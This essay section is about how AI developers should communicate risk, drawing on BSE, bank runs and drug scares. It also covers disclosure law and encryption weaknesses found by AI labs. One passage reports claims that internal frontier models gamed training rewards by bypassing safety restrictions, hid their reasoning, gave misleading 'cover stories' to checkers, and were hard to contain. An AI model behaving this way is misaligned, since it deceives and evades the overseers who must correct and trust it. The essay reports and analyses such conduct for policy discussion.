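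Other episodes are closer to what he has in mind. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The evacuation was orderly, but about 144,000 people left when the advice applied to only a few thousand.

A bank run is a harder case, because warning of one can cause it. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Customers queued the next day to withdraw their savings, and the queues shrank only after the government guaranteed deposits on 17 September. Each customer acted sensibly, since the last in line might have lost money. An announcement that AI could break the encryption protecting bank accounts might have a similar effect.

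Even an accurate warning can do serious harm. In October 1995 Britain's drug safety committee warned doctors that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about one in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning was true, but it meant very little to women without the original risk. Amodei's "doubling or tripling" estimate for biological weapons also leaves out the starting likelihood, so few readers will know whether success was likely to begin with.

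### British reassurance about BSE

The British government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is the standard example of failed reassurance. Government vets identified the disease in cattle in November 1986. For the first half of 1987, officials restricted what vets could tell others about it.

In February 1989 an expert group led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that the risk to people was "remote", but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. That November the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. This sensible precaution probably saved many lives.

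Ministers then talked as if no risk remained. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer said everyone could eat British beef safely. His successor repeated the reassurance in 1993.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The most likely explanation was exposure to BSE, or mad cow disease. Within a week, the European Union banned British beef exports. The human disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

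In October 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", because ministers had believed the risk was remote. They were so worried about an alarmist overreaction that they ran a "campaign of reassurance", which the inquiry called a mistake. When the truth came out, people felt betrayed and trusted official statements about risk less.

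The BSE inquiry found that officials had not explained the possible danger even to the people who had to enforce the precautions in slaughterhouses. In 1995, inspectors found spinal cord still attached to carcasses from which it should have been removed. A worker who has heard that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to clean a carcass carefully. Similarly, an engineer who has heard that AI catastrophe is science fiction may take less care to isolate an AI system during a test.

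BSE is only one case, and it was investigated and is remembered because the reassurance failed. The more alarming forecasts about BSE were also badly wrong. In 2000, one team of epidemiologists calculated that the evidence was compatible with as many as 136,000 deaths. Candour in 1990 would not have saved most of the victims, since many had probably eaten infected meat before the 1989 ban.

It would, however, have protected the government's credibility if ministers had said that the risk was probably small, that nobody was sure, and that this was why they had banned certain parts of the cow. Research by van der Bles and colleagues (2020) suggests that they would have lost little trust. In five experiments with 5,780 people, giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly, whereas describing uncertainty in vague words reduced it more. These results are encouraging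 for developers willing to give a range, and are another reason to avoid phrases such as "a decent chance".

AI companies start with less public trust than British ministers had. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes Amodei describing a public that suspects companies or governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". People who already think that may see an AI company's warning as part of the scheme. But they would trust the company even less if they found out it had concealed a risk.

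### Is it enough to warn and keep building?

Amodei warns about a technology that he also sells. Quartz described his January essay as delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital", which was partly a remark about his motives. But even if he is completely sincere, he faces the harder question of why he is still developing a technology that he says may be dangerous.

Under American product liability law, manufacturers must warn customers about dangers they cannot reasonably remove. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a warning does not excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have adopted a safer design. For example, a saw maker can't leave off a cheap blade guard and print a warning on the box instead. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that warns of a danger must still take whatever reasonable steps would reduce it.

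What counts as reasonable depends on competitors. Axios reported in January that Amodei describes a "trap" in which AI is so valuable that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. If one careful company stopped, less careful ones would take its customers. *On the adolescence of technology*, a critical response to his essay, objects that the world is heading for likely extinction while "the responsible one" can see a path only to a slight moderation. This objection assumes a very high risk of extinction, but anyone who puts the risk at even 10% should also find a slight moderation rather meagre.

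Whether a company does more good by staying in the race depends on how much risk it adds and how much it removes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if the company had never existed. Competing makes its rivals hurry, which adds three percentage points, and its safety research removes one. Its warnings and example would then have to remove more than two points for the public to be better off. Nobody knows these numbers, and a company is badly placed to estimate them fairly, because the risk it adds is embarrassing and the risk it removes is flattering. The calculation for stopping now would also be different, since a company can't undo the hurry it has already caused.

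Some warnings make it especially hard for developers to carry on as before. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company whose chief scientist believes this has a responsibility to publish the warning and also, at some point, to slow down or explain what has changed. Pachocki said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

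By this standard, a warning is a first step. Amodei has also called for a slowdown, offered to admit evaluators and delayed Anthropic's next model by six weeks. Whether these steps are enough depends on how dangerous the models are, and some of his employees think they are very dangerous.

### What employees told Axios in November

Mills based her report of 24 November on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, those models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, but others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

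The sources gave technical reasons for warning the public. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a model is rewarded for passing a test. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. Researchers have also relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models now write less of it, and some have produced a misleading "cover story" for whoever is checking.

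Researchers with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the remarks Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that the internal models are hard to control.

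Two dozen people are a small fraction of the companies' staff, anonymous sources may be unusually worried, and readers can't check what these sources saw. But outside testers have noticed part of the same problem. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The report is awkward for Amodei's argument because executives had spoken publicly about these risks in general terms, but the public learned from leaks how worried the staff were about particular models. If developers have a duty to share what they learn before anyone else, that duty should cover models they have not released and may never release.

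### What the law already requires

The law already requires some disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The table lists the largest developers' main duties.

| Law | What they must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
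| SB 53 | Their framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed at least yearly |
| SB 53 | A report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessment | The public | By release |
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | About every three months |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days |
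| SB 53 | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | That a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk" | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

Both laws send the most sensitive information to officials rather than the public. This is a sensible compromise between candour and secrecy, but it leaves gaps. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face on that ground. The developer would have to report it if the model had deceived the developer to escape controls outside a test, in a way that showed a materially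 greater risk of catastrophe.

Disclosure laws leave a larger gap for models that a company never releases. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, but summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests. The European duties apply mainly to models on the European market. If Anthropic and OpenAI decide to keep their strongest models internal, as some of their staff have suggested, the public will be legally entitled to less information about them.

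SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule covers reassuring statements as well as alarming ones, but it probably doesn't cover Huang's remarks, which are about AI in general.

SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not protect them if they tell a journalist, so Mills's sources probably couldn't rely on it. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader and allows people to go public if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent.

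### The limits of candour: weaknesses in encryption

Developers sometimes find a danger that a full public warning would make worse, as with the weaknesses in internet encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government. Anthropic (2026) said in the companies' joint statement of 5 December that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models.

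The companies disclosed that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said the findings did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and recommended moving to those standards quickly as a remedy. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they had previously expected this to take several more years.

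They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not name the affected systems or say how much easier an attack had become. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so the statement shows what officials and companies together were willing to say.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent. But three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called for an immediate move to new encryption because, it said, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

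The two messages are compatible, and a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it will take to change the encryption, and z the years until an attack works. Some secrets will come out too early if:

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years, needs three years to change its encryption, and faces an attack that will work in eight years. A record sent in year three, just before the change is complete, must stay secret until year 13, but anyone who copied it could read it in year eight. The hospital is therefore already late, even though no attack works yet. Starting the change now would reduce the damage, but it would not protect records that someone had already copied.

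"Not immediate" therefore gives a reader no idea of z, the number a hospital or bank most needs. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve. The companies may not know z themselves, or may think even a rough date would help attackers, but they could still have said which reason kept them from giving one.

Goldwasser does not think the foundations of digital security are crumbling (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She thinks cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying to break them, and she would rather find a weakness now than later. She wants careful disclosure, as well as closer cooperation among AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as Fortune noted above her article.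 She is calm, as the British government was about BSE, but unlike the government she tells people what to change and why.

The statement is strongest on efficacy information and weakest on evidence, because outsiders can't verify any of the findings. Officials can, which makes the statement more credible than an executive's unsupported word. Security researchers also set deadlines to keep secrecy from becoming permanent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so 90 days would be far too short. But Anthropic and OpenAI set no date, and until they publish more, outsiders can't judge whether "not immediate" was a fair description.
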